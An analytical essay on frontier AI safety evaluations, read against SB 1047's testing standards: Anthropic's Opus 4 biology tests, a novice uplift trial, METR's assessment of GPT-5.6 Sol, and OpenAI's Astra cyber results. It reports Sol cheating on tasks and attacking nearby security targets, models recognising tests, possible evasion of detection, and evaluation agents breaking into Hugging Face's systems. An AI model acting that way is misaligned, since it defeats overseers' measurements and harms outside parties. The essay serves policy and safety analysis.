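In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used before, though it had not established that the model needed them. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into levels, and AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus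 4 did so much better than its predecessor on key tests that the company "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3.

Anthropic explained in its announcement that the policy requires the higher level even for a model that the company has not yet found to be sufficiently far below the danger threshold. This is close to SB 1047's "reasonably exclude" standard. Under the bill, as under the policy, a developer that fell short could still release the model if its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic released Opus 4 with software that monitors conversations and blocks help with biological weapons, and with more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights.

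Anthropic describes the tests in its system card, the technical report it published with the model. In the main trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the internet group an average of 25 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, a ratio of 2.53. A group using the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent, a ratio of 1.70.

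Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to that limit to rule out the danger. This was sensible because the groups were so small. If the internet group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the ratio would have been 2.86, and Anthropic reported a margin of 13 points either way on that average.

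The other tests did not settle the matter.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times | 2.53 times | Acceptable |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | Danger |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | In between |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it | Danger |
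| Weapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Acceptable |
| Evading checks on DNA orders | A complete design that evades several checks | None | Acceptable |

Anthropic gave little weight to the image questions because an older, weaker model had also beaten the experts on them. It didn't give much weight to the knowledge questions either, because it thought the human grading was unreliable. The company relied on an overall judgment. To set a pass mark before training, as the July 2024 text of SB 1047 required, it would also have needed a rule for combining results like these.

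Anthropic also ran no chemical, radiological or nuclear tests of its own. It relied on British and American government institutes for analysis of chemical risks, and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological tests. To protect secrets, that agency shared only high-level results with the company. Without the details of those tests, Anthropic would have found it hard to keep the replicable test records that SB 1047's final text called for.

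On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced a similar finding about cyberattacks in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. The company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

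Twenty-five days later, the company concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the delays and new safeguards that followed, and the plan to release the model but initially limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Here, too, the failure to rule out a danger led to restrictions rather than a permanent ban.

OpenAI's threshold differed from the bill's, however. The company had rated its previous models "High" rather than "Critical", but a model rated "High" might still have been able to help cause $500 million of damage to a power grid. Such a model could have had a hazardous capability under the February draft.

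### A biology trial with 153 novices

Anthropic's trial graded written plans. Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, questioned whether developers' biology tests measure how much a model would help an amateur build a weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provided some of the missing evidence by testing novices in a laboratory.

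The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The people assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

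Four people in the group with models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five in the group without them (6.6 percent). These similar rates don't show that the models were no help, because so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them.

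Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubled success rate would have required about 250 people in each group.

The researchers got a more informative estimate by combining all five tasks in the trial. Access to the models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with access also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. These analyses suggest a modest benefit, though the researchers devised the combined estimate after seeing how few people had finished.

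The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. They had only four hours of training in how to use them, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst case, especially as models and users improve.

A developer could not use this trial to rule out that its model doubles a novice's chances. The trial could more plausibly form part of a case for reasonable assurance, because the combined estimate makes a threefold increase on a typical task unlikely. Under "reasonable care", the developer would get credit simply for running such a demanding trial. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven leading developers and lists a controlled trial of human uplift (how much a model improves people's performance)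 for only one, Anthropic. A developer accused of carelessness for not running one could have pointed to five others, though industry custom would not have been a complete defence.

The trial's length is another difficulty. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial, and the paper appeared the following February. A developer that ran a trial this long before every release would have to delay each finished model for months or rely on results from an older model.

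### Cheating and recognising a test

Tests without human participants are faster, but their results can depend heavily on how testers score them. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete in half its attempts. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the suite had more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

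Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 percent interval 5 to 40). Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, 24 times the first estimate.

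METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, because the model's scores on other benchmarks and the general trend in AI suggested that it was not far ahead of its rivals. This was a reasonable professional judgment, but it did not come from the planned measurement. If a developer had promised under the July 2024 text to hold back any model with a time horizon above 24 hours, whether Sol passed would have depended on a scoring rule, and even its lowest estimate had an interval that extended past 24 hours.

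METR's independence was limited too. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A model that can tell it is being tested might behave well only for that reason. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI measured this ability in September 2025, and METR saw substantial signs of it in Sol. The earlier calculation, which derived an upper limit on risk from 3,000 failed attacks, assumes that the model would respond to a real attacker as it did to the testers.

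OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets nearby, to see whether they would break the rules by attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. With its normal safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. This may be a real improvement, but METR had warned in June that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought testers could not settle this in an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

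Sol cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI had caught other incidents of bad behaviour through its own monitoring and told METR about them. METR took some reassurance from this that OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too.

### Tests that found danger

Some tests gave much clearer results. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have included information about those flaws, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

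Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected web browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, including one that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer. It can't have memorised flaws that were unknown, so contamination does not explain these results. They also settle whether Astra can carry out such attacks, which failed attempts could not have done.

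Anthropic's tests found a difference between its two new models, and outside experts came to similar conclusions. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned both models for three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, but Sonnet 4's improvements were not significant enough to increase harm. Other outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had seen. These findings make it less likely that the difference was an accident of one trial, although the outside assessments did not exactly repeat Anthropic's tests.

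Developers can also rule out abilities that are well beyond a model. Anthropic decided that Opus 4 did not need the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, partly because red-teaming suggested that the model was still unlikely to help experts much in developing new weapons. In July 2026, Anthropic treated a later model, Claude Opus 5, as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. "Reasonably exclude" was therefore a workable standard for models well below the threshold, which is roughly how the limited duty exemption was meant to work. The standard became harder to meet as models approached the threshold, where Anthropic says evaluation takes longer.

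### The same results under three wordings

The table gives estimates of whether the published evidence would have satisfied each version of SB 1047's testing clause for one type of harm, assuming the bill covered all three models.

| Model and danger | "Reasonably exclude" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, biological weapons | Doubtful | Probably passes | Probably passes |
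| Claude Opus 4, biological weapons | Fails | Arguable | Probably passes |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyberattacks | Fails | Arguable | Probably passes |

It is doubtful whether Sonnet 4 would have met the first wording. It scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the two long virology tasks, and Anthropic would have ruled out the danger at scores below 50 percent. Anthropic judged that the model was below its threshold of concern overall, but the February draft also required developers to exclude the possibility that a model came close to being dangerous.

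For the two stronger models, reasonable assurance would have depended on the safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around Astra's restrictions on cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That overstates the real risk, because OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors suspicious accounts, and repeated attempts aren't independent. Still, the model's refusals alone wouldn't have been enough for reasonable assurance, and a court would have needed evidence about how well all the protections work together.

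Anthropic's evidence for Opus 4 had a similar weakness. Its testers, and outsiders paid to report flaws through a bug bounty programme, had found a few potentially effective ways around the new filters. The company said it had identified fixes and that experts needed significant effort to find such methods. A court might have accepted this as reasonable assurance, since the July text did not require certainty. The same evidence would have been much harder to accept if Anthropic had published the model's weights.

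OpenAI and Anthropic would both have had a good case under "reasonable care", because they used several kinds of test, brought in experts and added safeguards when the results were worrying. OpenAI also built a new benchmark after it suspected contamination, as a careful developer would. Anthropic's case would have been weakest on chemical weapons, where it relied on other organisations' analysis.

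### Safety cases

Developers with mixed results need a way to argue from the evidence to a decision. Other industries with dangerous products use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published with sensitive details removed, is an early document of this kind. It argues that the safeguards on Opus 4 met the company's own standard.

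On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

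OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI reported that it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

A safety case is closest to the July 2024 wording. It has to support a conclusion about the system, but it can include safeguards and allow for some doubt. The proposal is therefore evidence that a leading developer considers reasonable assurance a sensible goal, but it doesn't show that anyone can yet provide it for the strongest models. The proposal also leaves the developer to judge its own safety case. OpenAI's decisions may go to an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but neither is independent in the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is.

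OpenAI has also argued that international standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Such definitions would have made any of the bill's three wordings easier to apply. In December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold.

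According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI wants to base its proposed thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also does not specify how to enforce the limits.

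### Harm during a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident, along with the early findings about Astra, as a sign of growing risk.

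SB 1047's release ban would not have applied, because it exempted training and reasonable evaluation. The bill's general duty to take reasonable care had no such exemption, but it concerned critical harms. The Attorney General would therefore have had to show that the evaluation created an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, which is much more serious than a break-in.

Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. But testers often turn safeguards off to see what a model can do, and the February draft's definition of hazardous capability gave them a reason to do so. A more thorough test can therefore be more dangerous to run. The first two wordings set how much the tests had to show and left this danger to the bill's separate rules on security and shutdown. Under "reasonable care", a court could also have considered whether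 a careful developer would have let the agents reach the internet. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the test environment to find the weaknesses first.
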